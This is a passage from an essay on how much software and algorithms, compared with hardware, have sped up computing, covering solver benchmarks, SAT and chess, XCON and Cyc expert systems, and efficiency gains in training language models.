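That answer depends on how he averaged. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi compared the same two versions of CPLEX and found an average gain of 67.9, compared with Bixby's 29,530. The likely reason is the time limit of 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours. On the same hardware, the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the limit, against 67% for the 2007 version. If the old solver would have needed a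 year for a problem, the comparison records only eight hours, and most of the gain disappears. Bixby multiplied the gains between successive versions. The limit hides less of the gain that way, but the result depends on which problems count at each step. Koch and colleagues warn that a researcher can produce any speed-up by adding problems that the old solver can't finish and allowing more time.

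Bixby's factor of 400 implies a hardware gain of roughly 2,800 since 1991. Combining Lodi's figure for the years to 2007 with Bixby's for Gurobi afterwards gives an algorithmic gain of about 2,600, nearly equal to the hardware gain. The evidence therefore supports rough parity between algorithms and hardware much more firmly than it supports a 400-fold lead for algorithms.

*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) multiplies a 780,000-fold software gain by a 570,000-fold hardware gain to get a total speed-up of 450 billion. Its hardware figure is 200 times the one Bixby's comparison implies, probably because it reflects machines with far more processors than an integer-programming solver can use efficiently.

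Koch and colleagues made a more careful comparison for the years after 2001. For each problem, they used the fastest solver from each period, because solver rankings vary greatly between problems. The table shows their averages next to the earlier figures.

| Test | Years | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear programming, Bixby | To about 2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 |
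| Linear programming, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 |
| Integer programming, Bixby | 1991–2015 | 1.1 million | 2,800 (implied) |
| Integer programming, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 |

After 2001, algorithms doubled the speed of integer programming about every 3.4 years and of linear programming every 6 years, while hardware speed doubled every 4.4 years. The newer solvers could use eight threads while most of the old ones used one, so some of the gain attributed to algorithms may come from extra processor cores. Overall, though, the figures probably understate the algorithmic gain, because new solvers finish in seconds many problems that the old ones could not finish in any reasonable time.

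Solver speeds are still rising. In 2020 no leading solver used graphics processors, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes increasingly effective use of these processors for linear programs.

### A contest between old machines and old programs

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested all four combinations of old and new solvers with old and new hardware. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In the late 1990s, solvers began to work out which choices had caused a combination of values to fail and to add a rule against repeating them.

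They took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and gave each solver 15 minutes on each of 200 problems. The old machine was a Pentium III from 1999 and the new one was a Xeon bought in 2019. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, problems that at least one solved | 87 | 124 |
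| New solvers, problems that at least one solved | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old machine did slightly better on average than old solvers on the new machine, and both combinations solved 124 problems when each group's results were pooled. New hardware alone adds 37 problems to the pooled total, as does new software alone. Together they add 111, so a third of the gain appears only when both are new. One cause may be that programmers tune new solvers to new machines. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 77 problems on the old machine, fewer than the 93 that a solver from 2003 solved on the new one.

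The benefit of faster hardware also varied widely between old programs. On newer hardware, the 2003 solver solved 93 problems instead of 37, while Grasp, from 1996, solved 76 instead of 73. The test leaves out part of hardware's progress because each solver ran on a single core. It may also understate the new solvers' advantage, because Fichte and colleagues avoided problems that were far out of reach for the old ones. Rough parity between hardware and algorithms is a reasonable reading of the results, and Fichte and colleagues claim little more.

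### Chess and Grace's six domains

Grace collected data on SAT, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (including integer programming) and machine learning. She concluded that in many of these areas, gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Elo is a rating scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Grace attributed about half the improvement to hardware, which gives programmers more credit than Moravec did. Her estimate is rough, because her sources support very different answers. Studies of the weaker programs of the 1970s suggest that looking one level further ahead added 200 points and required six times the speed, or about 77 points per doubling of speed. For the much stronger programs of the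 2000s, the rating lists imply 0 to 30 points per doubling. If speed doubled every two years, hardware contributed between 0 and 39 of the 50 points a year.

There is good evidence that software mattered in computer chess. On equivalent hardware, version 4.1 of the program Rybka was rated about 200 points higher than version 1.1, the best program of 2006. Nearly all the progress after 2006 came in one jump in 2008, whereas earlier progress had been fairly smooth.

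Her SAT figures come from competitions held between 2007 and 2011, where solvers improved by only 5% to 15% a year. She trusts such contests more than retrospective studies because the organisers choose the problems before they know which ones will show progress. At 15% a year, speed would rise 16-fold in 20 years, close to the 20-fold gain that Koch and colleagues measured for hardware over a similar period, so the slower rate does not contradict the tie that Fichte and colleagues found. Algorithms kept up with hardware partly because single-core speed was growing much more slowly than it had in the 1990s.

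Grace also warns that qualities people can measure easily may improve faster than vaguer ones they care about more. For example, a speech recogniser's error rate on a standard test is easier to track than the range of real conditions in which it works.

### More than a hundred algorithm families

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid choosing only the successes. They pointed out that the presidential advisers' claim about "many areas" relied on data from linear solvers alone. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to assemble 113 families of algorithms, each made up of exact methods for the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with problem size than that of earlier algorithms in the family.

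Sorting a list shows why problem size matters. Bubble sort repeatedly compares neighbouring items and swaps any that are in the wrong order, which takes about *n*² steps for *n* items. Merge sort sorts small pieces and combines them, which takes about *n* log₂ *n* steps.

| Items | Steps at *n*² | Steps at *n* log₂ *n* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times |

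A processor that is 20 times faster sorts any list 20 times faster, but the gain from a better algorithm grows with the length of the list. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, replacing bubble sort with merge sort is worth about 10 years of hardware progress for a list of 1,000 items and 23 years for a list of 1 million. Sherry and Thompson also found that better algorithms helped more on larger problems across the algorithm families they studied.

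| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced a method whose number of steps grows exponentially with problem size with one whose steps grow far more slowly. Some families haven't improved because their algorithms are already as good as mathematics allows. Comparison sorting, for example, can't do better than *n* log *n* in the worst case, so the gain from reaching that limit can't be repeated.

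Their criterion misses much practical progress. The solvers behind Grötschel's figure mostly use the simplex method, whose worst-case running time is still exponential after decades of better implementations. The ellipsoid method has a much better guarantee, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* notes that no implementation of it has performed satisfactorily. Judged by worst-case growth, the ellipsoid method was the breakthrough and the gains in the solver table hardly count.

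Sherry and Thompson checked whether algorithms with better growth rates had larger constant factors, and found almost no sign of it in the 65% of families they could reconstruct. But they counted steps on paper rather than timing programs, so the solver tests are better evidence of how fast heavily used software can become. Their survey is the best evidence that progress is uneven. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which reviews this literature, also finds that some areas stagnate while others improve rapidly.

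Within a single algorithm family, improvements come as rare, large jumps. Grace saw fairly smooth curves because a benchmark averages over many problems and a solver combines many small ideas. A forecaster can extrapolate such a curve with some confidence, but has little basis for predicting when the next jump will come on a particular problem.

### Compilers

In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting made a much lower estimate for compilers. He suggested comparing the speed of a set of programs with the compiler's optimiser on and off, and crediting the whole difference to research on optimisation. He assumed that the optimiser made typical programs four times faster and that the research had gone on for 36 years. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so on these assumptions compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. Programmers call this Proebsting's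 law.

Proebsting's fourfold figure is an assumption, but it looks about right. In Schardl's matrix example, switching on the optimiser made the program 3.3 times faster, and Koch and colleagues judged that compilers had little effect on their solver timings. A compiler has to preserve whatever method the programmer chose, so it can't replace bubble sort with merge sort in an ordinary program. Good compilers also make programmers more productive by letting them write in high-level languages without losing much speed, but Proebsting's experiment does not measure that benefit.

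### Algorithms found by AI

Until recently, people found nearly all of these improvements. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions are changed further. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice.

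Large matrices divide into blocks, so the reduction in multiplications compounds. The new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's when applied at six levels, which covers a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. That is a mathematical advance but a small gain in speed. In Schardl's example, just splitting the matrices into blocks to suit the memory made the program 2.3 times faster. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one routine used in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

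The method closely resembles Holland's genetic algorithms and also needs a fitness function. That function is easy to define for a matrix routine, because a computer can check the answer and count the steps. This makes faster algorithms an unusually good target for automated search. If such systems begin to find large improvements often, the historical rates will be a poor guide to future progress, since they reflect how many people were working on each problem.

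### Which claim about slow software fails

The solver tests refute the claim that programs, run on the same machine, speed up much more slowly than hardware does. For integer programming and SAT, better algorithms have contributed roughly as much speedup as faster machines, or more. A forecaster who counts only hardware could therefore predict machine intelligence too late. If the programs it needs became 50 times faster on the same machine, as integer programming solvers did between 2001 and 2020, the predicted date would move about eight years earlier, assuming hardware speed doubles every 18 months.

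The tests do not rule out slow growth in programmers' productivity, because they do not measure how much labour the improvements took. Faster algorithms also do not make software less brittle. Fichte and colleagues compared their search for 20-year-old code to "digging through a burnt library". They had to edit several old solvers before a modern compiler would accept them, and some crashed when built for 64-bit machines. One program, BerkMin, would not run at all on a recent version of Linux because the system around it had changed.

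Critics can also argue that algorithms can be sped up only once a working method exists. Dantzig's 1947 method solved linear programs slowly, and everyone agreed on what a correct answer was. In 2000 nobody had even a slow program with general intelligence that better algorithms could accelerate. Koch and colleagues found that when an integer program goes from unsolvable to solved, the cause is almost always a better algorithm, and that faster hardware matters more once a method works. If machine intelligence follows the same pattern, neither the price of computation nor the record of past speed-ups is much help in predicting when the first working method will appear. Both become more informative once one exists, as with trained networks, whose training has also become more efficient.

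## Expert systems: hand-written knowledge and the cost of maintaining it

In the 1980s many AI researchers thought expert systems were a working method that needed only more knowledge. An expert system uses a general inference engine to apply hand-written if-then rules. Expert systems are the closest precedent for a machine intelligence that people write by hand. The best-documented one, XCON, configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and was used long enough to have a maintenance record.

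### How a chain of rules works

Suppose a customer orders a processor in a cabinet with one free slot, and a disk drive. An invented expert system has three rules:

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| A | The order has a disk drive and no disk controller | Add a controller |
| B | A controller has no slot, and the main cabinet has a free one | Put the controller in the main cabinet |
| C | The controller is in the main cabinet, and the drive has no cable | Add a short cable |

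The engine keeps a list of facts about the order. On each cycle it finds the rules whose conditions match the facts, applies one and updates the list. At first only rule A matches. Adding the controller makes B match, and placing it makes C match. After that no rule matches and the engine stops. The sequence of steps follows from the facts, and the programmer never specified it.

When several rules matched at once, the language behind XCON generally preferred the one that matched more facts, on the assumption that it was written for a special case. A programmer could therefore add an exception without changing the general rule. Suppose tape units need the free slot, so the programmer adds rule D: if a controller has no slot, the main cabinet has a free one and the order includes a tape unit, put the controller in a second cabinet. Rule D overrides rule B, as intended. But rule C covers only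 the main cabinet, so the customer receives a disk drive with no cable. Rule D is correct, and its author could have avoided the fault only by knowing about rule C.

### XCON from 250 rules to 6,200

Digital let customers choose freely among hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors checked that each order was complete and worked out how the parts fitted together. Digital had tried three times to automate the job with ordinary programs and failed each time.

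John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University succeeded with rules. He recounts in *The Formative Years* that he took about three months to write a first version, then called R1, with 250 rules. A typical real rule was much longer than the invented ones. One he prints has eight conditions, and its only action is to start checking whether there is panel space for a component that connects terminals.

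Later counts by people inside and outside Digital include those in *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a Digital employee; *Expert Systems*, by Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), which reviews three projects; and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987).

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
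| Mid-1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Polit |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The last jump looks too large for a single year, so the 1986 count may already have been out of date.

Much of the growth came from expanding what XCON could do. Of the roughly 2,500 rules that programmers had added by the 1986 review, about 35% covered new types of computer and about 15% covered new tasks such as laying out cables. The other half refined what XCON already did.

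Digital set up a group of 12 to run the system. Five people maintained the rules, three collected component data, three worked on how the factories used the program, and one managed the rest. Each maintainer took about three months to learn the rule language, and the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. Digital later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for maintenance.

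By 1987 about half of the rules changed every year, according to Soloway and colleagues. That is around 3,100 rules a year, or a dozen every working day. Wright (1993) called this upkeep the system's most serious drawback and cited an estimate by Digital that 40% to 50% of its product knowledge changed each year. Most of the rule changes therefore probably reflected changes in Digital's products, and a conventional program describing the same products would have needed changes too, a difficulty that Brooks called changeability.

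XCON still paid for itself. By 1986 it configured more than 97% of Digital's VAX-11 orders, and *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University, puts the savings at $25 million a year. Digital had spent over 50 person-years on development. At $100,000 a person-year, a generous rate for the time, that is about $5 million, or ten weeks of savings. The savings figure is second-hand, but even a tenth of it would have covered the development cost in about two years.

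Successful systems like XCON were unusual. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) opens by describing its system as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to enter operation. That may be an overstatement, since Digital alone had several. But projects that companies abandoned leave no maintenance records, so XCON's history probably makes the method look more successful than it was.

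### Why adding rules became harder

Expert systems stored knowledge as rules to make it easy to change, and at first it was. In 1980 McDermott's team added about 100 rules to XCON to handle customers' special requirements and about 50 to configure incomplete orders in two ways. Nobody had planned for either, and the existing rules needed almost no changes. By 1987 Soloway and colleagues judged XCON's performance satisfactory but found the system increasingly difficult to change. Lanier later made a similar complaint about software in general.

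One cause was the number of possible interactions between rules. A set of 250 rules has about 31,000 possible pairs, and a set of 6,200 has 19 million. McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, which eliminates most of these pairs, but a maintainer still has to know which ones remain. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, add that programmers usually don't specify what each rule is for, so the next person has to infer it from the conditions.

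Exceptions added to the burden. In the spring of 1979 R1 could configure simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had about half the rules it needed. It had only a third, and he was surprised that special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. In a test that autumn, six experts checked R1's output for 50 recent orders and found only 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Yet between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The problems fell fairly evenly into five classes, and only two of these, wrong rules and missing rules, were failures of configuration knowledge, so the rules were at fault in perhaps one order in six. McDermott explained that the test had missed these problems because 50 orders are a tiny sample of all the possible ones.

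The experts also could not say everything they knew. For two subtasks they swore that they had told McDermott all of it, so he wrote those parts as fixed routines. They were wrong, and his team later replaced the routines with about 25 rules. Experts usually remembered missing knowledge only when they saw R1 make a mistake without it. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, called the stage of getting knowledge from experts the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". At Xerox, a team building an expert system to design the paper paths inside copiers found that no single engineer had all the knowledge. Some could produce plausible designs but couldn't analyse whether the designs would work.

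Small additions made the rules messy even when each one was right. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in a book on the medical program MYCIN, warns that programmers can hardly keep hand-crafted expertise consistent if it grows by small increments. The warning is about programs that a specialist and a separate programmer craft by hand. Rules were meant to solve this problem, but McDermott's R1 still had it. When his team rewrote R1 in 1980, they merged redundant rules and reduced their number from 750 to 500, even though the new version could do more. The rewrite took four person-months, and McDermott expected to need at least one more rewrite.

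Digital eventually tried a more thorough redesign and began rewriting XCON in a new rule language, RIME. RIME sorted rules by function, such as proposing the next step, rejecting a bad proposal or carrying out a step, so that someone adding a rule could see which others might compete with it. Two years after Soloway and colleagues assessed the redesign, members of Digital's team published *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, which looks back on a decade of building such systems. Digital had kept using expert systems, but the rewrite was expensive.

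McDermott wrote the prototype at 1,000 rules per person-year, but Digital added at most 56 per person-year as the system grew from 700 rules to 3,500. This comparison exaggerates the decline, because the later staff also collected data, supported users and replaced old rules, and replacements don't raise the total. Still, those other duties are unlikely to explain all of a nearly twentyfold slowdown.

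### Common sense and the Cyc project

XCON's narrow task made these problems manageable. In 1984 McCarthy, who had told Moravec that AI lacked theory rather than speed, used MYCIN to show how a program can fail at the edge of a narrow task. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would have died of cholera. MYCIN's rules linked symptoms to diseases and treatments, but as Bobrow and colleagues point out, it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how treatment helps. A programmer could add a rule about cholera in an afternoon, but nobody can list in advance every case where a doctor would rely on common sense.

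MYCIN's developers tried hard to keep it flexible because they expected many doctors and programmers to work on it. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, they acknowledged many areas of inflexibility they saw only in hindsight.

In 1986 Holland called expert systems brittle because they respond well only within a narrow field, and people have to step in when the task shifts even slightly. XCON fits his description. In October 1980 Digital extended it from the VAX-11/780 to the closely related VAX-11/750, and two members of the group had to write the new rules. Holland wanted programs to generate their own rules, strengthen the ones that led to success and discard the rest.

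Before he started Cyc in 1984, Douglas Lenat had written programs that discovered mathematical ideas by applying rules of thumb. Each made promising progress and then stalled, and he concluded that they needed a broad base of common sense. Cyc was a project to enter by hand the facts that people rarely bother to state, such as that dead people stay dead. Lenat predicted that once Cyc contained enough of this knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments.

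Building Cyc up to about 30 million assertions took roughly $200 million and 2,000 person-years. It never achieved the self-sustaining learning that Lenat predicted. A company he founded sold Cyc for particular uses, but the project did not produce the general common sense it was meant to produce.

Cyc's staff added about 15,000 assertions per person-year, or seven or eight an hour. If common sense needed a hundred times as many assertions as Cyc had, writing them at that pace would take 200,000 person-years and $20 billion, which a large government could afford, so slow entry was not the problem. But nobody knew how many assertions were enough, or whether assertions were the right form for common sense at all. Cyc could have failed for either reason, so its failure does not prove that common sense is too large to write down.

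### Whether faster machines would have helped

XCON had a speed problem, and better software solved most of it. By August 1980 a typical order took 15 minutes of processor time, up from two and a half minutes the year before, because orders had grown, some needed a second pass, and Digital had moved the program to a slower machine. Charles Forgy, the main designer of the rule language, rewrote the inference engine in a faster language, and timing studies suggested that this would cut the time to about a minute and a half. A computer a thousand times faster would cut it further, to about a tenth of a second, but Digital's staff would still have to change half the rules every year.

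Extra speed had little else to offer. Chess programs use it to search deeper, but McDermott (1980) explained in *R1* that his program used its knowledge to produce one acceptable configuration and did not explore alternatives. This is the best support in the record for the critics' claim that faster hardware does not make up for slow progress in software. One exception was a group of experimental systems that reasoned from first principles about how a device works, which Bobrow and colleagues said were usually too slow for large practical jobs. Faster machines would have helped there, though people would still have had to write the principles.

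Moravec's reply to the precedent as a whole was that the slow computers of the period could run hand-written rules, but learning had to wait for faster machines. On this reading, XCON's costs resulted from weak hardware, and its record is consistent with both his view and his critics'.

Cyc is a better test, because Lenat's team kept writing assertions by hand through decades in which computing became more than a thousand times cheaper. The method relied on people to supply the knowledge, and faster machines did not make it produce the learning that Lenat expected. This counts heavily against any forecaster who expects programmers to write a mind. Kurzweil was not one of them, because he relied on self-organizing methods. Researchers later gave up writing most of the knowledge by hand.

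Digital's experience also suggests why that change might work. The experts could not state all their rules, but they could spot the errors in a finished configuration. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders. Its maintainers used the reported errors to decide which rule to write next, while a method that learns from examples could have used the corrected orders directly.

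## Training in place of programming

Training removes the job of writing rules, which kept XCON's maintainers busy. A program compares a neural network's answers with examples and adjusts the network until the answers improve.

### What happens in a training run

The smallest complete example is microgpt, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in February 2026. Its 200 lines of Python train and run a small language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text. Karpathy wrote in *microgpt* that the file holds the whole algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency".

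The data are about 32,000 names, according to Julio, in *Demystifying AI*. The objective is to guess each letter of a name from the letters before it. The network's behaviour depends on 4,192 numbers called weights, which start out random. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It feeds a name to the network, which gives a probability to each of 27 possible next characters (the 26 letters and a marker for where a name starts or ends).
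2. It calculates the loss, which is high when the network gave the real next character a low probability. For a probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*.
3. It works out how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Programmers call this backpropagation.
4. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

A training step with a step size of 0.01 lowers a weight from 0.50 to 0.48 if the loss rises by 2 for each unit added to that weight. An untrained network gives each character about one chance in 27, which is a loss of 3.3. The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026) reports that 1,000 rounds of training lower the loss to about 2.37, or one chance in 11.

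The run adjusts 4,192 weights, after which the network can generate new names. No programmer specified which letters tend to follow which. To generate place names instead, a programmer would change the data file and rerun the same program. People still choose the network's design, the data and the objective, but they no longer extract knowledge from experts and write it down.

A larger network doesn't need a longer program, because its size is a setting in the program. Karpathy's nanochat, a complete chat system that includes training code and a web page for talking to it, has about 8,000 lines. Willison (2025) reports that a version that can hold a conversation can be trained in four hours, for about $100, on a rented machine with eight AI chips. At the roughly four lines an hour in QSM's records, nanochat would take one programmer about a year to write.

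The best-known figure for how much code training can replace comes from Google Translate. In 2016 Google moved its Chinese-to-English service, which handled about 18 million translations a day, to a neural network, according to Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*. Engineers often repeat a claim, usually credited to Google's Jeff Dean, that 500 lines of code replaced 500,000. The claim is second-hand, and the 500 lines can't include TensorFlow, the large library they call. The old system had also learned much of its content from translated texts, so the comparison isn't purely between written rules and training. Even if the true ratio was far smaller, Google got a better translator with less code.

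### Software 2.0 and its revision

Karpathy generalized from such cases in *Software 2.0*, an essay his website dates to November 2017. He called instructions that a programmer writes "Software 1.0" and the weights of a network "Software 2.0". According to Full Stack Deep Learning's lecture notes *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), he argues that the second kind can be found automatically because training searches only among programs that vary continuously, where backpropagation shows which way to move. This answers part of Lanier's complaint that a programmer can't tell from a crash whether a change was in the right direction, because a small change to a weight usually changes the loss by a small, measurable amount.

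Karpathy revised the scheme in 2025 to include "Software 3.0", in which people program a language model in English and the prompt serves as the source code. Trencseni's *Karpathy* (2025), a summary of Karpathy's talk, gives Tesla's replacement of C++ rules with vision networks as an example of the earlier change. But Trencseni objects that networks have not displaced hand-written code in operating-system kernels, browsers, games or most business logic, which is a fair correction to the 2017 claim. Payroll, for example, has to follow stated rules exactly, so there is little reason to learn it from examples. Training took over where people could recognise a right answer but not state the rule, as in vision and speech, which were the abilities Moravec wanted.

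### How performance follows computation

Developers can predict much of a network's improvement from its compute, the total arithmetic in the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted the formula

loss = 1.9 + *a* × compute^(−*b*)

to small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. They found *b* = 0.093, so ten times the compute removes about 19% of the avoidable loss. An earlier study they compare theirs with found 0.154, which would remove 30%. Either way the returns diminish, but a developer gets them by paying for more computing, with little new code.

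Lower loss matters only if it brings more ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best reproduce 1,324 actual scores. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and its expected score follows an S-shaped curve as the gap between the two changes. Capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year.

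The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to newer models, with the scale set so that GPT-5 scores 150. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 142.7 that December and 147.1 in April 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning training have gained only 6 points a year. In reasoning training, a model works through problems at length, and a program rewards it for correct answers. This change in training method accounts for much of the recent pace, and extrapolating from compute alone would not have predicted that contribution.

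The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, doubling every six months. Over ten years, that is an increase of about 1.3 million-fold, compared with 32-fold under Moore's law. Developers made up the difference with more chips, longer runs and specialized chips. They can justify the cost because they can copy the finished weights, like any other program, for millions of users. Spending can't rise this fast indefinitely, so the growth in training compute is a less dependable basis for a 30-year forecast than the price of hardware.

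### Better algorithms, better data or more scale

Part of the improvement comes from needing less compute for the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimated this part by subtracting the gains due to added compute. They measured how capability rose with compute in three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. On average, compute growing 4.1-fold a year would add about 0.24 a year to capability. The frontier was gaining 0.55 a year, and they credited most of the remainder, 0.30, to better algorithms and data. Gaining 0.30 from compute alone would take about six times as much compute, so they concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year.

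Ho and colleagues' range for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability runs from 1-fold to 50-fold, mostly because different Llama families give different estimates. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold fall each year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold fall. The estimate is higher when added compute raises capability less, because compute then explains less of the improvement and matching the remainder takes more compute. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the most efficient training, whether or not they were the most capable, they estimated a ninefold fall, with a range of 3 to 40.

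All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without particular innovations. Together, the innovations made training 7.9 times more efficient than for an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Including other studies' estimates for data and other changes brings the total to about 76 times. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a gain of 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023.

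Gundlach and colleagues accounted for much of the missing gain by comparing algorithms at different scales. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that needed more compute. Extending the curves gives a 352-fold advantage at 2023 levels of compute. Dividing compute better between larger networks and more data gave another 3.7-fold gain, and the total came to about 3,360-fold. At small scale, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than Moore's law would have delivered.

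Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the LSTM results a long way, from runs of less than 10^17 operations to 10^22. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated that changes of this kind were negligible, though its evidence was a statistical fit to published models, which is weaker than a controlled experiment. I therefore trust the figure of 3,360 less than the finding that the gains depend on scale.

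It is also unclear why they depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing, in which case they might find other methods when it stops growing. Otherwise, a halt in hardware growth would also slow software progress. It would slow the search for new methods too, since an idea that works only at large scale may look useless in a small test. The cost of each trial that Hanson asked about is therefore largely compute in this field.

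Better data may matter more than either explanation implies. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes an experiment that paired each year's public training recipe with each year's public text collection. From 2019 to 2025, better text cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, again less than the product of the two gains. The models were small, the questions were fairly easy, and the results depend on the choice of test. A collection that included medical papers and program code did worse than one made of web pages linked from Reddit, probably because the questions resembled web prose.

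Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the estimates and guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting gains from the later stages of training. It notes that at this rate DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released about six years earlier, though the two networks have broadly similar designs.

| Source | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year |
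|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Mostly first-stage training | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Mostly first-stage training | 9 times (3 to 40) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023, against an LSTM | 2.1 times |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 2019–2025, small models | 1.6 times |
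| Epoch AI | All training, a guess | 10 times (2 to 50) |

Even the lowest figure implies a doubling about every 18 months, compared with 25 years or more for programmers' output in the Finnish and American records.

### The work that people still do

Training shifts developers' work from designing algorithms to curating large, varied and clean datasets, according to Andrej Karpathy's abstract for a talk, Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and related costs.

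Some of that money buys training environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check on the result. They supply the fitness function that Holland thought was missing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argues that a system that was close to learning the way people do wouldn't need its skills built in this way.

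This is the best surviving version of the old objection, because adding environments skill by skill resembles adding rules to XCON. But an environment defines success and leaves the method to training, and Digital's experts would have found defining success easier than writing rules. One environment can also produce any number of practice attempts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that data will slow progress without stopping it. Checks will be much harder to build where a good result takes years to recognise, as in running a company.

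People also maintain the code around the network. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this burden in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Technical debt is the future work of maintaining hastily written or assembled code. They judged that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. By Brooks's formula, a perfect tool for writing the learning code would then save about a twentieth of the programming. The 5% is a guess based on experience, not a survey.

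The network also creates technical debt that ordinary programs don't have. If one input to a trained model changes, retraining may alter the weight on every other input, which Sculley and colleagues summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Other teams may rely on a model's output without telling its owners, so an improvement to the model can damage those teams' products. A model can also influence its own future training data. If a shop's program recommends certain books, customers buy more of them, and those sales are then used to train the program on customers' tastes. Rule D caused similar trouble in the invented expert system, but there a maintainer could at least read the rules.

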